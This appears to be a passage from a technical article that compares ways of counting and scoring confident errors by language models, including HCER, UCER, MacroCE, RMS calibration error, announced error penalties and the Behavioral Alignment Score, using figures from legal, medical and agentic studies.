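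Mielke and colleagues published enough figures to work out all three rates, at least approximately. The original BlenderBot gave 1,062 confident replies to 3,793 questions, and the version with the calibrator gave 72. The last two rows are baselines that ignore the calibrator:

| System | High-confidence errors | Error rate among confident answers | Confident errors per question | Confident share of errors |
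|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 916 | 86% | 24% | 25% |
| Calibrator chooses the level | 44 | 61% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Always "expresses uncertainty" | 21 | 78% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Always "answers confidently" | 3,371 | 92% | 89% | 96% |

The last two columns are nearly identical because about 95% of all replies were wrong, so dividing by the number of errors gives almost the same result as dividing by the number of questions.

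The calibrator moderately reduced the error rate among confident answers, from 86% to 61%, and cut each of the other two rates by about 95%. Most of that larger improvement comes from sounding confident less often. Confident replies fell from 1,062 to 72, and high-confidence errors fell from 916 to 44. If the 72 replies had been wrong as often as the original ones, there would have been 62 errors. So the drop in confident replies accounts for the fall from 916 to 62, and their better accuracy accounts for the fall from 62 to 44. If we instead lower the error rate first and keep all 1,062 confident replies, errors fall to about 649. The drop in confident replies then accounts for the rest, which is still more than two thirds of the total fall.

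The always-hedge version hedges regardless of whether its answers are right. It makes fewer than half as many high-confidence errors as the full system, so it looks better on two of the three rates. Its error rate among confident answers is higher than the full system's, but it gave too few confident answers for that comparison to be conclusive.

None of the three rates counts right answers that the model hedged. Mielke and colleagues also published a table of how each reply's tone changed. Of the 1,062 replies that originally sounded confident, 1,000 ended up hedged, two went off topic and 60 still sounded confident. Many of the 1,000 had been right, but hedging a reply cannot raise a count of confident errors.

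### Confident errors per question in law and medicine

In 2026, two groups of researchers gave names to the number of confident errors per question. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, call it the High-Confidence Error Rate (HCER) and present it as a new metric. They tested the consumer versions of three products that people in India use for legal questions: ChatGPT (with GPT-5.2), the search assistant Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp (underlying model undisclosed).

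The researchers built 60 contract-law test cases from real judgments, removing names, dates and places so that the systems could not simply recognize a famous case. Ten cases concerned specific relief, mostly India's 2018 changes to that law. Courts used to have discretion over whether to order a party to carry out a contract, but now they must, with some exceptions. For each case, the system gave a verdict, the law behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. A wrong verdict with a score of 9 or 10 counts as a high-confidence error.

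The formula for HCER divides these errors by all 60 cases. But the abstract describes HCER as the percentage of "incorrect verdicts delivered with dangerous certainty", which could easily mean the confident share of errors. The two give very different numbers:

| System | Mean confidence | Wrong verdicts | High-confidence errors | Confident errors per question (95% interval) | Confident share of errors |
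|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 7 | 4 | 6.7% (2.6% to 15.9%) | 57% |
| Perplexity | 8.8 | 14 | 9 | 15.0% (8.1% to 26.1%) | 64% |
| Meta AI | 9.1 | 19 | 19 | 31.7% (21.3% to 44.2%) | 100% |

John and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, so those in the table come from Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions. The difference between ChatGPT and Meta AI is too large to be due to chance, but ChatGPT and Perplexity may not differ at all. All three systems answered the same cases, which can make a comparison more precise. The strongest possible evidence of a difference between ChatGPT and Perplexity would be if Perplexity made all four of ChatGPT's high-confidence errors plus five more, and even then an exact test gives a p-value of 0.06.

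ChatGPT had the highest mean confidence but the lowest HCER, which is possible because HCER also depends on accuracy. Perplexity made 2.25 times as many high-confidence errors as ChatGPT. It made twice as many errors overall, and the share made with high confidence was only slightly higher, so nearly all of the difference comes from accuracy. Meta AI was wrong almost three times as often as ChatGPT, and a larger share of its errors were high-confidence, since it gave every wrong verdict a 9 or a 10.

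A lawyer who receives a verdict with a score of 9 would want to know the error rate among confident answers. John and colleagues don't report how many verdicts got a 9 or a 10, but the mean scores put bounds on that number. If all scores were whole numbers and the means cover all 60 cases, between 41 and 57 of ChatGPT's verdicts must have scored 9 or more, so its error rate among confident answers is between 7% and 10%. The range is 16% to 39% for Perplexity and 32% to 59% for Meta AI.

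The prompt probably raised the scores. In it, John and colleagues told each system that it was a senior jurist equivalent to a justice of India's Supreme Court and asked for "a definitive verdict". They acknowledge that this may have produced some of the confidence, and say that HCER describes errors under this particular task. The request for a definitive verdict conflicted with the marking scheme on one question, which was whether the 2018 changes apply to older contracts. The right answer was that the law on this point remained unsettled, but Meta AI treated it as settled, with a confidence of 10.

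John and colleagues suggest that the errors come from "precedent overfitting", in which the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the newer law. The systems did get a larger share of the specific-relief cases wrong, 12 of 30 verdicts compared with 28 of 150 on the other cases. But most of the errors, 28 of 40, were in areas of contract law that the researchers included as settled controls. They also don't break HCER down by type of case, so except for Meta AI, where every error was confident, readers can't tell whether confident errors were more common under the new law.

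John and colleagues present the result as a challenge to Kadavath and colleagues' finding that language models mostly know what they know. But Kadavath and colleagues mostly tested base models and read their confidence from internal probabilities, while John and colleagues asked consumer chatbots to rate themselves. The results could differ for that reason alone. John and colleagues' paper cites neither Lin and colleagues nor Mielke and colleagues, so nothing in its references suggests that HCER continues those experiments.

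Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, use the same formula under the name Unsafe Confident Error Rate (UCER), with a threshold of 0.8. They asked five models 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. These are the results for the unmodified questions:

| Model | Wrong answers | Mean confidence | UCER | Confident share of errors |
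|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2% | 0.81 | 3.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 21.6% | 0.91 | 18.0% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0% | 0.91 | 22.2% | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 0.90 | 24.8% | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.2% | 0.99 | 49.8% | 99% |

Here the best model, GPT-5, has a low rate mainly because it gave high confidence to only 20% of its wrong answers. GPT-4o gave high confidence to 83% of its wrong answers, so it made more than five times as many high-confidence errors, even though it was wrong only about a quarter more often. The gap between these two models therefore reflects mostly confidence, whereas the gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity reflected mostly accuracy. For Mistral 7B, the metric measured little besides accuracy, because almost every wrong answer counted as a high-confidence error. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the researchers also report how many answers were wrong.

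### When harder questions lower one of the rates

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested language models as agents that could use tools such as file search to work out an answer. Sánchez wrote fictional financial documents and 41 questions about them. Most questions required combining facts from several documents. Six models from six companies answered each question three times and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition, the models had a folder with only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other, the folder also held many irrelevant ones.

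Sánchez reports that with the full folder, 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. This is the confident share of errors, 72%. It leaves out another 14 wrong answers that came without a readable number. His appendix lists how many answers fell into each range of confidence and how many of them were right, which is enough to compute all three rates for both conditions:

| Folder | High-confidence errors | Error rate among confident answers | Confident errors per question | Confident share of errors |
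|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the needed documents | 92 | 13% (of 703) | 13% (of 731) | 91% (of 101) |
| All documents | 120 | 18% (of 659) | 16% (of 737) | 72% (of 167) |

Adding irrelevant documents made the models worse by two of the rates and better by the third. With the full folder, they made 28 more errors at a confidence of 80 or more and 38 more below 80. Because most of the additional errors were below 80, the share of errors made with high confidence fell. That is a good sign for the models' ability to notice a hard question, but a user who relied on answers with a confidence of 80 or more would have been wrong more often.

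The choice of rate also affects how models compare. With the full folder, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max got 32 answers wrong and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 26, but Qwen3.8-Max gave a confidence of 80 or more to 15 of its wrong answers, compared with 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sánchez declines to rank the models because most of the differences in accuracy are within chance variation, and repeated answers to 41 questions are not independent evidence. The comparison still illustrates how a more accurate model can make more high-confidence errors.

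Sánchez's paper also contains a "confident-wrong rate" that doesn't use a confidence threshold. It counts all wrong answers except those a model gave because it had used up its search budget. In the full folder, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 55% of its answers after it had used up its budget, so this rate was 5.7%. With a threshold of 80 and all answers included, its confident errors per question come to 14.8%.

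All of these figures depend on a grading program that made mistakes. Sánchez checked the program after the experiment and found that it often rejected right answers written in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading, the share of errors made with high confidence fell from 72% to about 50%. Such mistakes especially distort a count of confident errors because most right answers carry high confidence, so a right answer marked wrong usually counts as a high-confidence error.

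Unlike John and colleagues, Sánchez cites Lin and colleagues' paper among several earlier works on verbalized confidence. That paper sets no threshold for high-confidence errors, so his count does not come from it. He does not cite Mielke and colleagues.

### Fewer confident errors through abstention

A model can also avoid a confident error by abstaining, or declining to answer. Its coverage is the share of questions it does answer. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) tested the effect of allowing abstention by asking GPT-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no questions from 11 subjects, such as epidemiology, sports and technical standards, under three prompts. The first prompt required an answer. The second, a cautious prompt, allowed the model to abstain if the question was too vague to answer responsibly. The third, a self-critical prompt, also told it to check its reasoning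 first. Okutomi counted a wrong answer as overconfident if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.8.

Okutomi reports rates, which correspond to roughly these numbers of answers:

| Prompt | Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | High-confidence errors | Confident errors per question | Confident share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 100% | 340 | 192 | 112 | 21.1% | 58% |
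| Cautious | 42.7% | 169 | 58 | 15 | 2.8% | 26% |
| Self-critical | 57.1% | 205 | 99 | 34 | 6.4% | 34% |

Some of this improvement comes from answering fewer questions. If GPT-4.1-mini had abstained at random on 57.3% of the questions, its confident errors per question would have fallen from 21.1% to about 9.0%. They actually fell to 2.8%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 63.9% to 74.4%. So the cautious prompt, unlike the always-hedge version of BlenderBot, did more than reduce the number of answers.

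The cautious prompt produced 97 fewer high-confidence errors, but also 171 fewer right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm of a confident error compares with the benefit of a right answer, which none of the three rates measures. Okutomi therefore also used a squared penalty that assigns 0.25 to each abstention. By that measure, the self-critical prompt improved results in epidemiology and social statistics but made results worse in other fields, including literature and technical standards.

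He also tested whether the rate of overconfident errors predicts which subjects the self-critical prompt will help in. It did so fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match), but the plain error rate did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.85. Both figures are very uncertain because there were only 11 subjects, but they give no sign that counting only the confident errors is a better guide than counting all of them.

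Okutomi mainly asked whether overconfident errors are fragile, so that a small disturbance would reveal them. He added random noise to the input of three open models and measured how much their hidden states moved. Among questions that GPT-4.1-mini had answered with high confidence, the hidden states moved about as much on the ones it got wrong as on the ones it got right. This fits his idea that a false answer can be just as stable as a true one. However, the open models may have got different questions wrong, so the experiment can't rule out that their own confident errors are fragile.

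Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested abstention from the other side, by making it the only acceptable choice. They removed the right option from each medical question and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place. Choosing anything else counted as a hallucination, meaning an answer without support:

| Model | Chose an unsupported answer | Mean confidence | UCER | ECE |
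|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 0.86 | 42.8% | 0.486 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2% | 0.87 | 42.4% | 0.491 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.2% | 1.00 | 76.0% | 0.760 |
| GPT-5 | 80.8% | 0.69 | 18.6% | 0.600 |

GPT-5 had by far the lowest UCER, even though it chose unsupported answers more often than any other model in the table. It usually gave those answers a confidence below 0.8, so most of them didn't count toward UCER. GPT-5 would be the safest model for someone who treats a confidence of 0.69 as a warning, but GPT-4o would be safest for someone who reads only the answer. ECE also ranks GPT-4o above GPT-5.

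The table leaves out Llama 3 8B because its published figures are inconsistent. It abstained on 15.6% of the questions and chose an unsupported answer on 79.8%, but these rates should add up to 100%. Its UCER of 82.8% is also higher than its rate of unsupported answers, which is impossible if both rates cover the same questions.

The replacement option, "insufficient information", also describes the change poorly, because the question contained as much information as before and only the right answer had been removed from the list. A model that could answer the original question would have been right to reject this option as false. "None of the above" would have been accurate, though Kadavath and colleagues found that their models chose that option too rarely as well.

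### Moving the threshold or the confidence

The thresholds in these papers are conventions. John and colleagues used 9 out of 10, and Okutomi used 0.8, as did Tahermazandarani and colleagues. Sánchez says that his threshold of 80 was his own choice, and he plots every wrong answer so that readers can try another threshold. Raising it to 90 reduces the number of high-confidence errors in his full-folder condition from 120 to 86. For GPT-5.6 Sol the number hardly changes, from 24 to 22, but for Fable 5 it falls from 18 to 9. Fable 5 therefore made three quarters as many high-confidence errors as GPT-5.6 Sol at a threshold of 80, and fewer than half as many at 90.

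Even the choice between "at least" and "more than" can change the count. The formula for UCER counts wrong answers with a confidence of 0.8 or higher, but Tahermazandarani and colleagues write "greater than 0.8" in their text. Models tend to write round numbers, so many answers may have a confidence of exactly 0.8.

Small changes in confidence can have large effects for the same reason. Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to the medical questions. The strongest said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-4o mini's mean confidence fell only from 0.90 to 0.86, and it got slightly more questions wrong. But its UCER fell by about a third, from 24.8% to 16.2%, and the confident share of its errors fell from 84% to 51%. Its ECE fell much less, from 0.193 to 0.176. They conclude that the warnings did not meaningfully reduce any model's confidence.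 That is a fair reading of the mean confidence and the ECE, but by their own safety metric, the warning seems to have worked rather well on this model.

A developer can use this sensitivity to improve a model's score without improving its judgment. Telling a model never to write a confidence above 8 out of 10 would bring its HCER to zero. A more respectable method can have a similar effect. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) describes a way to adjust the confidence of medical classifiers, with results for PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on medical texts, on MedMCQA. The adjustment brought confidence much closer to accuracy, with these results at a threshold of 0.7:

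| PubMedBERT | Share of answers above the threshold | Error rate among confident answers | Confident errors per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54.1% | 42.9% | 23.2% |
| After | 10.0% | 18.2% | 1.8% |

After the adjustment, confident errors per question fell to less than a tenth, but the ranking of answers by confidence stayed nearly the same. *MedBayes-Lite* shows this by plotting the error rate against the share of answers a user accepts, starting with the most confident, and the curves before and after the adjustment are almost identical. So a user could have got nearly the same result from the original model by accepting only its most confident 10% of answers.

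The adjustment is still worthwhile, because answers given with a confidence of 0.7 are now right roughly 70% of the time, and the paper reports the loss of coverage. But the example shows that even the error rate among confident answers can fall a great deal while a model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To measure that ability, researchers have to compare error rates at equal coverage or use AUROC.

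### How many confident errors to expect

As with Model C, the right number of high-confidence errors is usually not zero. For a calibrated model and a threshold of $\tau$, the expected number is the sum of each confident answer's chance of being wrong:

$$\text{expected } H=\sum_{i:\,p_i\ge\tau}(1-p_i)$$

A count well above this number points to overconfidence, and one well below it to underconfidence.

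Sánchez gives the mean confidence of the answers in each range, so the formula can be applied to his results. These are the answers with a confidence of 90 or more in the full-folder condition:

| Model | Answers | Mean confidence | Expected errors if calibrated | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76 | 94.0 | 4.6 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 85 | 93.1 | 5.9 | 7 |
| Fable 5 | 81 | 93.5 | 5.3 | 9 |
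| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 98.4 | 1.9 | 22 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 101 | 97.4 | 2.6 | 22 |

Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made about as many errors in this range as their stated confidence implied. The other three models at the bottom of the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.2, made roughly 8 to 20 times as many as their stated confidence implied. Better grading would probably lower the actual error counts, but it would have to change nearly all of these three models' errors to correct answers to make them calibrated.

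The legal audit allows a rougher version of the same comparison. Suppose a score of 9 means a 90% chance of being right and a 10 means certainty. A calibrated system with ChatGPT's mean score would then have made at most about 3 high-confidence errors, and one with Perplexity's or Meta AI's mean score at most about 6. ChatGPT actually made 4, Perplexity 9 and Meta AI 19. ChatGPT's count is therefore compatible with good calibration, and Perplexity's is not far outside what chance could produce, but Meta AI was clearly overconfident.

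The confident share of errors can't be judged without knowing the rest of the model's answers. A model that states 95% confidence after every answer and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 90%, all of its errors are high-confidence errors. If the same model also answered much harder questions with low confidence and got some wrong, its confident share of errors would fall, even though none of its confident answers had changed.

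## Scores that charge more for a confident mistake

With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer adds one to the count of high-confidence errors whether its confidence is 91% or 100%. Wrong answers at 89% and right answers at any confidence don't change the count. Several researchers have proposed scores that avoid these faults, some by making the penalty for an error depend on its confidence and others by weighing errors against right answers.

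### Why a low calibration error is not enough

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, so overconfident errors can cancel out underconfident right answers in the same bin. Si, Min and colleagues (2022) showed in *Re-Examining Calibration* how much this can hide. Their system searched Wikipedia for passages relevant to a question, and a BERT model picked the answer out of them. It was right 35% of the time and had an ECE of 0.304. Changing the temperature lowered the ECE to 0.047. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on other questions, lowered it to 0.020.

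As an alternative, they proposed the macro-average calibration error (MacroCE), which uses no bins. It averages the error in confidence separately for the $n_R$ right answers and the $n_W$ wrong ones, then gives the two averages equal weight:

$$\text{MacroCE}=\frac12\left[\frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{\text{right}}(1-p_i)+\frac{1}{n_W}\sum_{\text{wrong}}p_i\right]$$

For a model that is right 90% of the time, each wrong answer counts nine times as much as a right one, so a few confident errors can't disappear among many right answers. The formula also has a simpler form:

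$$\text{MacroCE}=\tfrac12\bigl[1-(\text{mean confidence when right}-\text{mean confidence when wrong})\bigr]$$

Any constant confidence therefore has a MacroCE of 0.5. Changing the temperature improved the system's MacroCE only from 0.445 to 0.425, so the gap between its mean confidence in correct answers and in wrong answers grew from 11 to 15 percentage points.

Si and colleagues also tried another source of confidence, which they call ConsCal. It compares the answers of five versions of the model saved during training, and gives the final answer a confidence of 1 if enough of them agree and 0 if not. Twenty people then judged whether 100 of the system's answers were right, with five people seeing each kind of confidence score. Their F1 score combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers they accepted:

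| Confidence shown | ECE | MacroCE | People's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.46 |
| Original | 0.304 | 0.445 | 0.48 |
| After changing the temperature | 0.047 | 0.425 | 0.54 |
| ConsCal | 0.331 | 0.317 | 0.58 |

People did best with the method that had the worst ECE and the best MacroCE. Each group had only five people, but the result supports the view that ECE alone is a poor guide to whether confidence scores are useful. *CATfOOD* (2023) adopted MacroCE for similar reasons.

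But MacroCE is not a proper score. It uses plain distances, so the best confidence to report is always 0 or 1. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, raising its confidence lowers the expected MacroCE whenever $q$ is above the model's overall accuracy. A model that is right 35% of the time would score best by reporting full confidence in an answer with a 40% chance of being right. Si and colleagues chose plain distances because squared ones favour middling confidence, though they acknowledge that some applications need it. MacroCE is useful for testing whether confidence separates right from wrong answers, but it can reward the overconfidence that a count of confident errors is meant to catch.

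### How two benchmarks collect stated confidence

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each. In the main test, a grading model labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges it with "I'm not sure, but..."

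To measure calibration, the researchers used a separate prompt, "Please provide your best guess and a confidence score between 0% to 100%", and had the model reply in a fixed format. They sorted the answers by stated confidence into 15 bins of equal width and published the calibration curves, but no calibration error. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it. They also asked each question 100 times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as a measure of confidence. For OpenAI's o1-preview, this share roughly matched accuracy, so it was a better guide to accuracy than the percentages the model stated.

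Those models were from 2024, but other researchers have reused the method. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) applied it to questions about software development and found that every model it tested was overconfident. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models from different families still consistently state high confidence in wrong answers when given SimpleQA's prompt.

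Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in a paper of the same name, has 2,500 very difficult academic questions. The model states its confidence with each answer, and the researchers report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

$$\text{RMS error}=\sqrt{\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

RMS calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it gives more weight than ECE does to small groups with large gaps. When five of 100 answers have a gap of 0.6 and the rest have none, the ECE is only 0.03, but the RMS error is 0.13. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, notes that the square of the RMS error is the part of the Brier score that measures miscalibration. The RMS error leaves out the rest of the Brier score, so it shares a weakness with ECE. As *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation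 in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy gets a perfect RMS error of zero.

Researchers also choose different bins. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts answers by confidence and puts 50 in each bin, while *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses HLE's program with a bin size of 40. Bins this small produce an error by chance alone. With bins of 50, a perfectly calibrated model that states 50% every time would have an RMS error of about $\sqrt{0.25/50}=0.07$.

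At HLE's launch, every model had an RMS calibration error above 70%. Accuracy was low, so the models must have been overconfident. However, the choice of questions exaggerates their overconfidence, because Phan and colleagues tested each candidate question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Suppose a calibrated model states 80% confidence on 100 candidate questions and gets 80 of them right. Only the 20 it got wrong can enter the benchmark, so the model will have stated 80% confidence on questions it always gets wrong. SimpleQA has a milder form of the same problem, because a question was included only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Models that weren't used to choose the questions are less affected, though they may be misled by the same questions.

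### Announcing the penalty for an error

Neither benchmark's accuracy score gives a model any reason to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that this is a general problem. Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing, just as right-or-wrong rewards do in training. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine, including HLE, gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

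They propose that the instructions for each question announce a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p(1-t)-(1-p)t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering has a positive expected score only if $p$, the chance of being right, is greater than the target $t$. An error loses 1 point at $t=0.5$, 3 points at $t=0.75$ (the paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its formula) and 9 points at $t=0.9$. At $t=0.9$, an answer with a 95% chance of being right gains 0.5 points on average, and one with an 80% chance loses 1 point.

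Wei and colleagues had already suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers on SimpleQA, such as 9 points. They also reported an F-score, which combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. They warn that a model can raise this score by guessing when it has a 50% chance of being right, but the break-even point is lower, at half the model's current F-score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F-score of 35%, would gain from any guess with more than a 17.5% chance of being right.

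SimpleQA's launch results show why Kalai and colleagues want the penalty in the instructions. These are the average points per question that four of the models would have received:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 0.43 | −0.05 | −3.90 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | −0.23 | −5.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 0.29 | −0.07 | −2.96 |
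| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 0.06 | −0.14 | −1.68 |

With a penalty of 9, the model that gave the fewest correct answers scores best of the four, because it declined to answer three quarters of the questions. A program that always answered "I don't know" would beat all of them. But the models' instructions didn't mention a penalty, so the models couldn't adapt to it. If the instructions state the confidence target, a single model can in principle be best at every target by answering more often when the penalty for errors is low and less often when it is high. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Researchers can test it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets, without asking the model to write a percentage.

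For models that do write percentages, a user can apply the rule afterwards by accepting only answers with a confidence of at least $t$. The score is then the number of confident right answers minus $t/(1-t)$ times the number of high-confidence errors. Sánchez's results for models from 2026, with a target of 0.9 and about 123 answers per model, give:

| Model | Right at 90% or more | Wrong at 90% or more | Points |
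|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 71 | 5 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 78 | 7 | 15 |
| Fable 5 | 72 | 9 | −9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 22 | −102 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 21 | −107 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 79 | 22 | −119 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the highest number of confident right answers, but it lost 198 points for its 22 errors. The score is also sensitive to grading. If half of those errors were right answers that Sánchez's program had wrongly rejected, GPT-5.6 Sol's score would rise from −102 to 8.

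A high target needs a very reliable answer key. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are flawed. If a perfect model answered 100 questions and errors in the key made three of its answers count as wrong, it would get 70 points at $t=0.9$ and −200 at $t=0.99$. The score checks confidence only at the target. A model that is 99% sure of answers with a 91% chance of being right loses nothing from its overconfidence at $t=0.9$, because both figures are above the target. A model may also ignore the announced target because it follows instructions badly, which would look the same in the score as poor judgment of its own knowledge.

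Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that harm depends on the user and the application, so any common target is somewhat arbitrary. Their scheme also treats all errors as equally bad and does not account for answers that hedge or leave out a doubtful detail. A single false claim in a biography would make the whole answer count as wrong.

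Exams for people, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues found that most earlier AI research with penalties didn't mention them in the instructions, though a 2025 paper on "risk-informing" prompts did. They want existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a programming test, to announce targets, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing. *TCSAlgBench*, from September 2026, instead measures calibration in a separate run, using HLE's RMS error.

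### A score that covers every threshold

A single target is arbitrary, so Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) average over all of them. In *BAS*, they introduce the Behavioral Alignment Score, which uses the same points as Kalai and colleagues' proposal. They assume a user who accepts an answer if its stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$, and give every $t$ from 0 to 1 equal weight. A right answer then scores

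$$\int_0^s 1\,dt=s$$

and a wrong answer scores

$$-\int_0^s\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=s+\ln(1-s)$$

The BAS is the average number of points per answer. A right answer can earn at most 1 point, while a wrong one loses 0.19 points at 50% confidence, 1.4 at 90%, 3.6 at 99% and 5.9 at 99.9%, and the loss grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

If a model states confidence $s$ in an answer that has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected BAS score is $s+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$. The slope in $s$, $1-(1-p)/(1-s)$, is zero at $s=p$, so stating the true chance gives the best expected score. That score is $p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is 0 at $p=0$ and rises with $p$. BAS therefore doesn't reward deliberately wrong answers, unlike the logarithmic penalty in Damani and colleagues' guessing game.

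Wu and colleagues asked twelve models for an answer and a confidence on SimpleQA, on medical exam questions (MedQA) and on AIME, a mathematics competition. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. The table shows three pairs, with AURC as a measure of how well confidence ranks the answers. AURC is the average error rate as a user accepts more and more answers, starting with the most confident, so lower is better:

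| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 0.842 | 0.89 | −3.86 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Small | 10.9% | 0.826 | 0.89 | −1.63 |
| AIME | GPT-4o | 11.7% | 0.738 | 0.77 | −5.06 |
| AIME | Mistral Small | 5.0% | 0.625 | 0.88 | −1.68 |

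Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium look the same on the first three measures, but Llama 3.3 gave far more of its wrong answers a confidence near 100%. Wu and colleagues attribute such differences to "rare but highly overconfident errors", but on SimpleQA these errors can't have been rare. They treat 100% confidence as 99.99%, so scores range from −8.2 to 1. The two models' average scores differ by 1.71, so Llama 3.3 must have scored lower than Mistral Medium on at least 18% of the questions.

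All twelve models had a negative BAS on SimpleQA. A model that always states 0% scores 0, so a user who relied on the models' confidence scores would have done worse, averaged over all thresholds, than one who never accepted an answer. On MedQA, where accuracy was between 75% and 92%, every model had a positive BAS.

The simplest remedy was to ask for three guesses with probabilities and keep the most probable one, much as Tian and colleagues had done with four. On SimpleQA, this raised Llama 3.3's BAS from −2.97 to −0.25 and left its accuracy about the same. Wu and colleagues also used 1,000 graded answers to correct the stated confidence with isotonic regression, which preserves the order of the scores. Llama 3.3's ECE fell from 0.681 to 0.015 and its BAS rose to 0.024. The correction removed the overconfidence, but the corrected scores were barely more useful than a constant confidence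 of 19.4% on every answer, which would have a BAS of about 0.020.

BAS also depends on where confidence is capped, an arbitrary choice that matters a lot for models that often write "100%". Wu and colleagues capped it at 99.99%, so a wrong answer at 100% loses 8.2 points. A cap of 99% would reduce the loss to 3.6 points, and a cap of 99.9999% would raise it to 12.8. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses BAS to evaluate AI agents, warns that a single error near certainty can dominate the score.

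The ordinary logarithmic score has the same problem, and Wu and colleagues found that it correlated closely with BAS across models and tests. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat underconfidence. If a model is right on one question and wrong on another, its logarithmic score is the same whether the model states 99.9% both times or 0.1% both times, but its BAS is −2.45 in the first case and about 0 in the second. Most models are overconfident, so this difference seldom matters at present. BAS would matter more for choosing between an overconfident model and an underconfident one.

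### What the scores add to a count

The three imaginary models that are each right 70% of the time make the differences easier to see: Model A (always 90% confident), Model B (always 70%) and Model C (95% on 60 questions and 32.5% on 40). The last row is Model C again, but with 100% in place of 95%:

| Model | Errors at 80% or more | MacroCE | RMS error | Points at $t=0.8$ | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
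| A | 30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −50 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| C | 3 | 0.28 | 0 | 45 | 0.50 |
| C, exaggerating | 3 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 45 | 0.35 |

The count of confident errors makes Model B look best, although a user who wanted at least 80% confidence would never get an answer from it. Kalai and colleagues' points correct this by giving credit for Model C's 57 confident right answers. The points are fairly easy to understand, since each error cancels out four right answers, but they don't change when Model C exaggerates its confidence. That exaggeration slightly improves MacroCE, lowers BAS by almost a third, and barely changes the Brier score, which goes from 0.116 to 0.118.

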